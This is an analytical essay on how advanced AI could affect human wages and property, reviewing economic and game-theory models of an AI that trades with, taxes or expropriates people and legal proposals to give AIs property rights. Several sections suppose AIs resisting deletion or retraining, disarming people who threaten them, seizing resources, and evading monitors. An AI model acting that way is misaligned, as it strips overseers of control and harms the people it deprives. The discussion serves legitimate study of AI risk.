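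Tabarrok objects that Barnett treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, meaning that one AI replaces the same number of workers in every job. If an AI can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people can specialise in economics. The AI in the earlier example is not a perfect substitute by this definition, since it does the work of 100 people when making A and 10 when making B, but the wage is still too low. Tabarrok accepts that higher human output does not guarantee high wages, because the price of what people make may fall faster than their output rises. His optimism relies more on new technology, investment and what the owners of AI will choose to buy.

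Imas told Patel in June 2026 that a new comparison of economists' labour-market forecasts still found disagreement in every direction, and that the field lacked the necessary data. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. An AI that costs slightly less than a software engineer can take the engineer's job while adding little to the wealth available to compensate displaced workers. Trammell thought AI could displace many workers while adding little wealth only in a narrow window, because AI good enough to replace that many people would probably also make the economy grow fast.

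### Customers without wages

People who lose their wages also matter less to firms as customers. Firms would have a reason to prevent this from happening on a large scale if they depended on workers' spending. Imas looked into the conditions under which AI could shrink the economy by impoverishing its customers. He told Patel that the owners of capital would have to reach a point where they wanted to buy nothing more, and would also have to stop investing. He considers this very unlikely when AI is opening up so many profitable investments. If he is right, the owners' spending and investment could sustain economic growth without everyone else's custom, which removes one reason for protecting workers.

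Patel described trade among AI-run firms as largely a closed loop, in which machines build factories and do research and it makes no difference whether a human makes the coffee. This economy could grow for as long as its owners preferred expansion to consumption, as some of the richest people already do. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend, but prefers to have it build more data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most, and so may end up with most of the wealth.

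AI systems might become consumers too. Economic models normally trace all demand back to human wants, because firms' profits go to people, who spend them. If AI systems owned assets and had goals of their own, their purchases would also count as consumption, and firms would compete for their business. Total consumption could then rise while human consumption fell. Imas saw no reason to expect an autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans. Noah Smith lists AI ownership among his worries, because his argument assumes that humans own AI and receive its profits.

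### Paying for a human

People may go on paying for some services because a human provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas (2026) calls these services the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. He compares AI's expected effect on the economy to the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. Imas expects AI to make manufactured goods and routine services cheap in the same way, leaving people with more to spend on relational services.

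Some of Imas's evidence comes from household budgets. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being one of a kind added 44% to the value of a print made by a human, but only 21% to one made by AI. This result is about the appeal of owning something exclusive, so it is only weak evidence that patients will pay extra for a human nurse. Imas says economists have hardly begun to measure how much people would pay to keep a human in a given job.

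Restrepo doubts that the preference for human work would survive a large difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his model, AI can make up for that lack by using more computing power.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers still receive a share of spending close to zero. He says this is because inventors kept coming up with other things to buy, and that AI would speed up invention. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he concludes that the taste for human services will slow the fall in labour's share but probably not keep it high. Imas replies that he claimed only that the share would remain substantial, not that it would hold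 steady.

Trammell's argument about labour's share is more convincing than Imas's, which rests on what rich people buy from the goods that exist today. But a small share of a huge economy can still be a good income. If output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 3%, total wages would be five times as high, although rising prices for land and energy could cancel much of the gain.

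Another difficulty is that people can pay for each other's services only out of whatever income humans still have. Suppose the people of a town receive 100 a year in dividends from AI-run firms, and spend 40% of their income on each other's services and 60% on goods made by machines. What they pay each other becomes income that they spend again, so their total income is about 167, of which 67 is wages. If the dividends stop, the whole 167 disappears. The townspeople can still cut each other's hair, but they can no longer buy electricity from the machines. Trade in human services can spread income to people who own nothing. It also gives workers some leverage over human owners who want human company, but not over an AI that has no such wants and would lose nothing if they refused to serve it.

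Governments could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, even when full automation is technically possible. Trammell told Patel that he expects such protections to be temporary, because AI-run political systems would eventually outcompete those that kept humans in charge. Even if he is wrong, the protections would last only while people had the political power to maintain them.

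### Horses

Horses are the standard example of workers that comparative advantage did not protect. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell steeply after cars and tractors arrived. Smith explains that horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and that land and labor had become more valuable in other uses. People are in the same position if the land and energy they need could be used to run AI instead.

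Tabarrok thinks people are better placed than horses were. In his view, engines beat horses by about the same margin at every task, which left horses nothing to specialise in, whereas AI's lead over people will vary from task to task. People can also use new technology, while a horse cannot drive a tractor. Imas adds that passengers used horses only to get somewhere, whereas a human may be part of what the customer is paying for. These differences are real, but none guarantees a wage people can live on.

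The analogy with horses fails more clearly outside the labour market. Horses owned nothing and could not vote, and their owners decided how many to breed and feed. When a horse's work was worth less than its keep, it had no other means of support. Many people own homes, savings or shares, and in democracies they can vote for taxes on AI. If a person can earn at most 10 A and needs 20 to live, property or public support has to supply the other 10. The growth models assume that property stays secure even when its owners have become too weak to defend it.

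## Game-theory models of a powerful AI that can trade or take

An AI strong enough to take people's property by force has no need to pay them wages or respect their savings. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the economist Joshua Gans, analyses this possibility using an existing model of a "jungle" in which anyone can take everything that a weaker party owns. In this model, an AI that is stronger than every human and always wants more ends up with all the resources, while one with limited wants takes only enough to satisfy them and people keep the rest. Gans thought that even a greedy AI might restrain itself, because it would have to delegate the work of seizing resources to other AIs that it might not be able to control.

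In the jungle model, nothing people do affects the result. Two papers from 2026 include people's responses in their models and reach opposite conclusions. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would usually stop short of taking everything, even if it cared nothing for people. Mohseni (2026) argues that people will stay as well off as they were before AI only while they have leverage over it or it is aligned with them.

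### Sanctions and rivals

Thompson's AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can either ignore the theft or take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity. In his first case, people are still strong enough to do this.

The AI would most like to steal and get away with it, but it would rather buy than be caught. It therefore buys if it expects punishment, which it does only if people would lose less by punishing the theft than they lose from the theft itself. Suppose people lose 20 by punishing. They would punish a theft that loses them 50, so the AI does not attempt it. If they would lose only 10 from the theft, they would let it go, so the AI steals. Thompson accepts this result and points out that societies tolerate some crime for the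 same reason. But in his model the AI steals only once. An AI that took 10 again and again could do great harm without any single theft being worth punishing, unless people built a reputation for punishing at a loss.

In the second case, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, each dominating its own area. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. The local AI can steal everything, or it can "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. It could also buy zinc, but never does, because skimming brings in more and costs nothing. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

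Whether the AI skims or steals depends on its patience. Let S be what it gets in the period when it steals everything, s what it gets in each later period once people have fled, and T what it gets in every period if it skims. Its discount factor, δ, is how much it values a unit of zinc next period compared with a unit today. With δ at 0.9, for instance, next period's unit is worth 90% as much. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) in today's terms, and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

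δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10. Stealing gives the AI 70 more now and 20 less in every later period. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 70, so the AI does not steal if δ is at least 0.78. If it valued next period's zinc only half as much as today's, it would take everything at once.

Rivalry between AIs helps people only if they can leave for one that would treat them better. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it wanted less zinc or was more benevolent. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, argue that rulers have seldom competed by treating people better. From ancient Mesopotamia to medieval Europe, serfs could not leave the land and free peasants had few alternatives, so rulers fought each other for territory instead of offering lower taxes. In their model, more competition for territory makes people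 worse off. The rulers waste on war everything that people save by no longer guarding against bandits, and total output can be lower than with no state. People might easily move their money between AI-run firms, but they could not move a farm or a zinc mine.

### A patient ruler

Thompson's third case has no exit, either because a single AI dominates all the others or because the AIs collude. Here he relies on Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily and continually but also used his army against roving bandits. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson argued that a thief with a secure monopoly, a "stationary bandit", gains when his victims produce more. He therefore takes only part of their income so that they keep working, protects them from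 other thieves, and pays for public works that will raise his revenue. Olson called this stake in the whole society's output an "encompassing interest". He compared such a ruler to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle, and thought the usual comparison to a wolf was misleading.

In Thompson's version, the AI taxes people instead of skimming from them. If it took everything, they would have no reason to mine as much zinc again. The condition on patience is the same as before, except that T is now tax revenue and s is what the AI can take from people who have lost the incentive to work. With the same numbers, the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be this patient because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up, so most of its existence lies in the future. One proposal from AI safety research is to build AIs that care only about the near future,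 which should make them less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns against this because, if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to refrain from taking everything.

Olson pointed out that rulers with an insecure hold on power confiscate whatever they can. An AI that could last indefinitely would have the same incentive if it expected a rival or a newer model to replace it within a year.

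Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021), in *On the Ends of the State*, tested whether a ruler's time horizon matters, using evidence from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Until 2009 the FDLR, an armed group with roots in the former Rwandan army and militias, controlled most villages in the chiefdom of Basile. It collected about $500 a year in poll taxes from each village, six times what it took by pillage, and administered justice in 94% of the villages it controlled. Then a force of 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove it into a nearby forest, from which it could still raid the villages but no longer tax them. Its pillaging there rose by 350%, while its pillaging elsewhere did not change. Henn and colleagues used data on the attacks to rule out the explanations that the group was retaliating or simply fighting the army. The result is what Olson would have predicted,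 though the comparison rests on only about 18 villages that the group had governed.

A former member of an armed group told the researchers that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". Other evidence from the region supports this. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, found that when demand rose for coltan, a bulky mineral that miners cannot hide, armed groups settled at the mines, taxed output and provided protection. When demand rose for gold, which is easy to hide, they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. These groups lived off what local people produced, so the studies show how patience affects a ruler who needs his subjects, but not how it affects a ruler who doesn't.

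Even a patient ruler leaves people with little. Olson thought that the self-interest that makes a bandit settle down also makes him take as much as he can, and he cited the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain as examples. Such a ruler raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. If he receives a third of national income, he pays for public works only as long as each additional dollar he spends adds at least three dollars to that income. A democratic majority would tax less, because its members also earn wages and profits, which high taxes reduce. An AI that received nothing from people except taxes would not have this reason to tax less.

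Other scholars think Olson judged stationary bandits too favourably. In Moselle and Polak's *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001), a ruler who taxes for his own ends can leave people worse off than organised banditry or anarchy would. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the ruler as a kind of profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits. This objection is weaker against Thompson's argument, since an AI that cares only about paperclips might pursue revenue more consistently than any human dictator has.

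Thompson also considers whether the AI would enslave people, and thinks his argument still applies. He says a patient AI would be a "rational slave-owner" that provided food, education and healthcare when these increased what it could extract, and that its self-interest would prevent gratuitous cruelty. However, self-interest would not prevent profitable cruelty, and did not in the Atlantic slave trade. Thompson's standard is whether people avoid catastrophe. People left with just enough to keep mining zinc meet that standard, although they may be far worse off than before AI.

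### Payment in advance

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc. It cannot expect tax revenue later, so nothing seems to stop it from taking everything. Thompson borrows a solution from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of trade in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century.

Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland from the Angolan coast to buy ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns, and villagers could not fight them off or chase them. So the villagers kept very little in stock and had the caravans pay in advance for goods not yet gathered. The caravans often paid in tobacco, alcohol or cloth, which the villagers soon used up, so a caravan could not come back and seize the payment. The villagers then delivered the ivory or rubber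 over months or years. Once a caravan had lent to a village, it had a reason to keep the villagers alive and to deter other caravans from attacking them, because they could not repay the debt if they were dead. Leeson drew this account from the reports of about 20 European travellers.

In Thompson's model, people decide first how much to mine. If they mine a lot, the AI steals it. If they mine only what they need themselves, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI either ignores them or pays in advance for more. It pays if

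β ≥ I/E

where E is what it gains from buying the zinc, I is what it could gain by ignoring people and doing something else, and β is how much it values a gain at the end of the deal compared with one at the start. If the zinc is worth 50 to it and its next-best project 40, it pays as long as β is at least 0.8. People then deliver what they promised, since otherwise the AI would take what little they had.

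People do better in this case than under the patient ruler by Thompson's own payoffs, although he presents it as the bleakest of his cases. The AI pays them for their zinc instead of taxing it away, because here Thompson lets them choose whether to work. Under the patient ruler, their output falls automatically if the AI takes too much, but they cannot threaten to stop work to get better terms.

Leeson found that credit gave villagers poor protection against caravans that wanted livestock or slaves. Villagers could leave rubber in the forest until someone had paid for it, but they could not do the same with their cattle or themselves. References to credit are rare in the first half of the nineteenth century and common in the second, after Angola had banned the slave trade in 1836 and ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. Villages that still had a lot to lose demanded tribute from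 every caravan that came to trade, so peaceful caravans helped to cover the losses from raids. Competition among caravans also helped villagers, since Leeson noted that a caravan with a monopoly could have left them barely better off than they would have been without trade.

Human labour is like the rubber, because it does not exist until someone does the work. Land and minerals are more like the cattle. An AI that could mine its own zinc would lose nothing if people refused to produce any. Thompson expects the AI to want human output because of comparative advantage, as he explains in a footnote. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that people's zinc is worth more than the land and energy they live on.

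### How much an AI would give up for human help

In Mohseni's model, the AI's need for people is a variable that can fall. People get a share x of a fixed amount of resources, and the AI gets the rest.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | Capability: how much the AI achieves of its own goal with each unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the share of its output that the AI could still produce without people |
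| α | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to human wellbeing, from 0 to 1 |
| s | The productivity of resources in human hands (unrelated to Thompson's s) |
| x̄ | The share that keeps human labour and institutions working |
| x_h | The share that makes people as well off as they were before AI |

In this model, human wellbeing is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Each extra unit of resources helps people, but by less than the one before. Before AI, people held all the resources and s was 1, so their wellbeing was about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can reach the same wellbeing with a smaller share, x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before.

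Consider first an AI with no concern for people. Without them it would have all the resources but only a fraction θ of its productivity, so it would produce κθ. If it gives people at least x̄, it works at full productivity with what is left and produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it will give up is 1 − θ. People need more than x_h to end up better off than before AI, and they need at least x̄ to be of any help. A deal that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if

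θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With x_h at 0.1 and x̄ at 0.05, the AI gains by paying people only if its independence is below 0.9. Its capability does not affect this condition, because capability multiplies the AI's output equally with and without people. Even an enormously capable AI would therefore gain by paying people if it could not manage without them, while a much weaker AI that could manage without them would have no reason to pay.

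People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. Suppose θ is 0.6, so the AI would lose 40% of its potential output without people. It could give up nearly 0.4 of the resources, about four times what people need to match their old standard of living, and still be better off. But if the AI has all the bargaining power, and people would lose half their pre-AI wellbeing by refusing, it will offer them only 0.05, just enough to keep them working. Their wellbeing is then about 0.39, or 62% of the baseline. When Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values, a deal that benefited both sides was possible without any alignment in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges tested and are not probabilities, but the gap between them comes from the AI's bargaining power.

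Competition among AIs would improve the terms for people. If several AIs wanted to work with people, they would bid against each other until people received the full 1 − θ. They would not bid any higher, so offers would shrink to zero as the AIs' independence, θ, approached 1, no matter how many AIs were bidding. Copies of the same AI might also bargain as one party instead of competing.

### When the AI needs nothing from people

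In Mohseni's model, people's leverage over an AI with no concern for them comes from the output it would lose without their help and the output they could destroy. They end up above the baseline only if these losses together exceed a fraction x_h of the AI's potential output. Once the AI is fully independent, it loses nothing without their help, so their only leverage is the output they could destroy. If x_h is 0.1, they must then be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce.

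That becomes harder as the AI becomes more capable. If people can destroy 2 units of output, that is 20% of what an AI with a capability of 10 could produce, but only 2% of what an AI with a capability of 100 could. Thompson's first case leaves this out because his AI and its penalties have a fixed size. Mohseni recommends preserving people's ability to penalize AI, on the grounds that no other leverage will remain. But an AI held back only by a threat would be better off without the people making the threat, so it would have a reason to disarm them.

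If people can neither help the AI nor hurt it, everything depends on alignment. To restore the baseline, the AI must give up x_h of the resources, which costs it κx_h of its own goal. In return, human wellbeing rises from nothing to the baseline, b. The AI gives a weight of 1 − α to its own goal and α to people, so the gift is worth making only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κx_h, which means that

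α > κx_h / (κx_h + b)

With x_h at 0.1 and b at 0.63, the AI's alignment must be at least 0.61 if its capability is 10, 0.94 if it is 100, and 0.99 if it is 1,000. This minimum applies however the two sides bargain. It approaches 1 as capability grows because a more capable AI gives up more with each unit of resources it leaves to people. This trend matters much more than the exact figures, which depend on the units in which the model measures paperclips and human wellbeing.

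Mohseni states that this result holds only if more resources always serve the AI's goal and the goal becomes ever more valuable to pursue as the AI improves. In the test with thousands of combinations, an alignment of 0.9 or more was necessary in about 42% of them when the AI had such a goal, and in none when it did not.

### Whether human output is still worth having

The two models are closer than their conclusions suggest. Thompson assumes that the AI gets more from taxing people (T) than it would get in later periods after taking everything (s). He explains s as the small amount that discouraged people would still produce. But an AI that had seized the mines could also run them with its own machines, and better machines would raise s. With S still at 100 and T at 30, the higher s is, the more patient the AI must be to hold back from taking everything.

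| What the AI gets in each period after taking everything (s) | Lowest δ at which it taxes instead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | None, so it always takes everything |

Once s reaches T, the AI's patience no longer protects people. A patient AI that could use the mines better than people do would have even more reason to take them, since it would value the extra zinc it would get in the future. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave. That is true only while human output is worth more to the AI than what it could produce itself with the same resources.

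His payoffs also stay the same from one period to the next. If the AI's machines were improving, a patient AI might tax people for years and take everything once it no longer needed them. During those years it would look just like Olson's rancher, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do later.

Thompson comes closest to Mohseni's question when he briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect of its projects, for example through pollution. People could then bribe it to do less damage, and the greater the damage, the stronger their incentive to find a way to pay. However, a bribe would work only if people had something the AI wanted and could not easily make or take.

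Mohseni's results are compatible with much of what Thompson says about an AI that still needs people. Both expect it to keep people alive and working, and in both models a strong enough AI pays them as little as it can. Thompson treats this as good news because he compares it with extinction, while Mohseni compares it with life before AI. Mohseni has the better argument about an AI that can do without people, because Thompson's three mechanisms for restraining an AI too strong to punish all rely on the threat of losing human output.

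### Cheap upkeep and indifference

Even if keeping people comfortable took almost none of a rich AI's resources, an AI indifferent to them would have no reason to do so. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He compared people who expect an AI to spare them some sunlight with someone asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault would refuse, even though $77 is a tiny fraction of his $170 billion fortune. He would also refuse to buy a biscuit for $77, even if he valued it at more than that, because he could get the same biscuit for much less elsewhere.

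The comparison works less well if the AI cares about people a little, and in this case Mohseni's model partly supports the optimists. The required alignment approaches 1 only if the AI becomes more capable faster than people learn to live on less. If s rises in step with κ, then x_h shrinks at the same rate, and the AI always gives up the same amount of output to restore the baseline. The required alignment then stays at about 0.73 however capable the AI becomes, even if it has all the bargaining power, so an imperfectly aligned AI could be good enough.

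Mohseni doubts that s can keep up, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far, while an AI with an open-ended goal can always use more resources. That seems right for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It is much less clear for an AI with a mixture of goals, some of which it could satisfy completely, and nobody yet knows which kind of AI the most capable systems will more closely resemble.

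Another objection is that an AI with no use for people might leave them alone. Matthew Barnett, who is pessimistic about wages, argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what people have, they would keep their old standard of living when bargaining failed. This holds only if the AI does not want the same things as people. If it does, it could make them poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy in an ordinary market.

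People may also care about more than consumption. Mohseni shows that if they value being able to correct the AI, it must be somewhat aligned with them, even if its own goals are limited and supporting people takes few resources. It must be more aligned when human oversight works better, because an AI that expects people to use their control loses more by letting them keep it.

### Rival suppliers, rival AIs and broken promises

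The models so far treat people as a single party, which makes their position look stronger than it is. Suppose several identical groups of people can supply an input that an AI needs. Each group would rather lower its price slightly than lose the sale, so they undercut each other until they get no more than they would have without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Yudkowsky's biscuit seller has the same problem. People gain from a deal only if the AI cannot get the input from someone else, for example because all the suppliers have agreed to sell only as a group.

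This affects proposals to control AI through the supply of chips and data centres. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI has no alignment, this elite stays above the baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above it when the AI's independence is only 0.5. The gap follows from assuming that ordinary people have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, so the calculation illustrates a danger without estimating its size. Mohseni concludes that control of computing affects who benefits as well as safety, since those who hold the leverage may not use it for anyone else.

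There may also be many AIs that developers copy, modify and retire. Mohseni assumes that variants which keep more resources for themselves spread faster. An aligned variant that gives a tenth of its resources to people then spreads more slowly than a selfish one that gives nothing, unless penalties take at least a tenth of the selfish variant's resources on average. If monitors catch half of the selfish variants and confiscate half of what each one has, the average penalty is a quarter, and the aligned variants win. If they catch only one in ten, the average penalty is a twentieth, and the selfish variants take over.

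If the monitors are AIs from the same population, fewer of them do their job as selfish variants spread. With the first set of numbers, selfish variants die out if they start below 60% of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. One well-aligned AI cannot make up for the rest, because an AI that gives its resources away holds a shrinking share of the total.

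The assumption about which variants spread is open to question, because developers choose which models to copy and customers choose which to buy. Selection among AIs might therefore resemble dog breeding more than competition in the wild. Mohseni counts such choices as penalties for misaligned variants. These penalties protect people only as long as developers and customers can tell which variants are misaligned and still decide which ones are copied and bought.

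An AI whose power is growing also has trouble promising people good terms, because it cannot guarantee them once it is strong enough to demand better ones for itself. People who foresee this may stop AI development while they still can, even if both sides would have gained from continuing. Mohseni modeled an example in which the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, under many different assumptions about its later independence and bargaining power. When the AI had no concern for people, they wastefully stopped development in 65% of these situations. With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rose to 86%, because the AI treated people so well at first that they had more to lose. It fell to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

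Thompson thinks a powerful AI might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people feel safe enough to produce more. Olson, whose account of the patient ruler Thompson relies on, was sceptical of such promises. An autocrat has every reason to promise never to confiscate property, but his subjects can never fully believe him because he can overrule any judge.

The promise will hold only if something other than the AI's later self-interest enforces it. Mohseni recommends building such commitments while people can still halt the move to more independent AI, because the terms of a later one would reflect the AI's greater strength. To know how much time is left, people would have to track how much AI still depends on them for labour, chips and electricity, as well as how capable it is. Even an early commitment would eventually have to bind an AI that might be able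 to outwit whoever enforced it, and Mohseni does not say what kind of device could do that.

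## Legal proposals that rely on contract and property rights

People usually rely on law to hold a stronger party to its promises. Several writers have proposed using it to protect humans from AI systems, by letting those systems own property and make contracts that courts would enforce. An AI with savings would have something to lose if it destroyed the legal system that people also depend on.

One version of the proposal assumes that AIs will want to keep trading with people. Another assumes only that AIs will want their own property to be safe, so it might still work even if human labour lost all its value.

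### A war that neither side wants

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base their proposal on trade. They start from present law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company may retrain or delete the system at will, and has good reason to if a replacement would serve the company's goals better. A capable AI with goals of its own would have an equally good reason to resist, because it could not pursue them once deleted. If it did resist, police and governments would side with the company, so the AI would face opposition from far more people than its owner.

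They treat this as a game between two players, humans and AIs, in which each can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack may involve only shutting the AI down, while an AI attack means permanently stopping people from interfering. The payoff numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
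| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. Humans do better to attack in either case, and the same reasoning applies to AIs. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

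Simple legal remedies don't help. Court penalties would do little to deter an AI that already expects people to delete it. A right not to be shut down would harm people about as much as it helped AIs, so people would be tempted to revoke it, especially if AIs were growing stronger. Salib and Goldstein compare this temptation to preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can. A contract between people and AIs not to attack each other wouldn't work either, because after a successful attack there would be no court in which to sue.

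### 1,667 small trades

Their remedy is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who harms them or damages their property. Corporations already have these rights. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, whichever side received its half first would gain by withholding the other half. A court that awards damages removes this gain. In the model, each side gets 3 if both honour the deal and only 2 if one of them breaks it.

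Each round of trade earns each side 3, while a successful attack earns 5,000. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would in general simply mean that more rounds were needed. That is true only for very patient players. If δ is the discount factor from one round to the next, an endless series of trades is worth

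3/(1 − δ)

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.9995 the whole series is worth 6,000, and it takes 3,583 rounds to pass 5,000. At 0.99 the series is worth only 300, so no number of rounds would be enough.

How demanding the 0.9994 figure is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade once a day, an AI can value next year's gains about 20% less than this year's and still meet the condition. If they trade once a year, the AI would have to be almost indifferent to delay. An economy with billions of contracts could meet the condition easily, so discounting alone does not rule out the proposal. A fall in the value of human work is a more serious problem. If a day's trade were worth 0.3 to the AI instead of 3, the AI would hold back only if it discounted next year's gains by about 2% or less.

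The 1,667 rounds must also be in the future. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 regardless of what it earned before, but a real attacker could keep its earnings and add the spoils, so only the trade it still expects would restrain it. If both sides know the date on which human work will become worthless, the AI does better to attack once 1,666 rounds remain, because the remaining trade is worth 4,998, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Humans who foresee this should attack one round earlier, AIs that foresee the humans' attack should attack earlier still, and cooperation can unravel back to the start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed end.

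Even when trade is worth more than war, each side needs some confidence that the other will keep the peace. A party that expects an attack does better to attack too, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If the future trade is worth 6,000, peace is the better choice only for a party that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to keep it. If the trade is worth 14,000, 10% is enough. This is why Salib and Goldstein want people to grant the rights early, while they could still dominate AIs instead. People would then be giving up that option, which would make the grant a believable sign that they meant to cooperate.

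### When people have nothing to sell

The proposal covers only AIs of what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, a wide range that extends below and above human ability. They exclude AIs strong enough to reliably defeat humanity. Such an AI might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. In their view, giving it rights or withholding them would make no difference, because "we are dead either way".

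They also say that the scheme fails if human labour loses its value to AIs. AIs might still buy land or minerals from people, but only until they had what they wanted. For the longer run, they rely on comparative advantage. An AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its computing power for the search. Like Noah Smith, they make an exception for an AI short of energy, which would gain by taking the power supply and leaving people to starve.

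In their account, the cost of war also gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both. But the range of acceptable divisions shifts in favor of whichever side grows stronger. If AIs had a 95% chance of winning and war destroyed only 5% of resources, they could expect about 90% from war, and people less than 5%. Both sides could still do better through peace, but people would get less than a tenth of all resources.

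People could try to deter AIs from going to war by threatening retaliation. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs much more than people. This threat would not depend on the value of human labour, and it would protect people for as long as AIs could not disable the system.

AIs with bank accounts could buy chips, weapons and political influence until they no longer needed peace, so Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight or invest in weapons, and they would have to open their records to regulators. They would have no right to reproduce freely. Because these AIs would own property, they could be fined for breaking the rules. Fines would not deter an AI that owns nothing and expects to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein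 also argue that rights could hardly make war more likely, because war is almost certain without them. But that near-certainty comes from the payoffs they chose. If companies can keep retraining their systems without provoking a war, people would be giving up a good deal of control to prevent one that would not have happened.

The evidence cited for peace through trade includes a study of Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had long traded, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither study shows how a group treats people whose work it no longer wants.

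### Fear of being next

In a 2009 post called *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that people could live safely among machines that neither needed them nor shared their values. He compared this to choosing a foreign country to retire to. Retirees have little work to offer the locals, but they can live well on their savings if the locals obey laws that protect property. If robots relied on the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they applied to people, they would have a reason to maintain that law.

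Guive Assadi gives a fuller account of that reason in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He argues that expropriation, taking property without the owner's consent or adequate payment, frightens every other owner. If AIs seized what humans own, each AI would have to wonder whether its own property might be taken next. The argument does not depend on AIs liking people, fearing them or trading with them.

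Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to deprive Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they don't do this partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. People would work and invest less, and even those who had shared Alaska's wealth would find less to buy.

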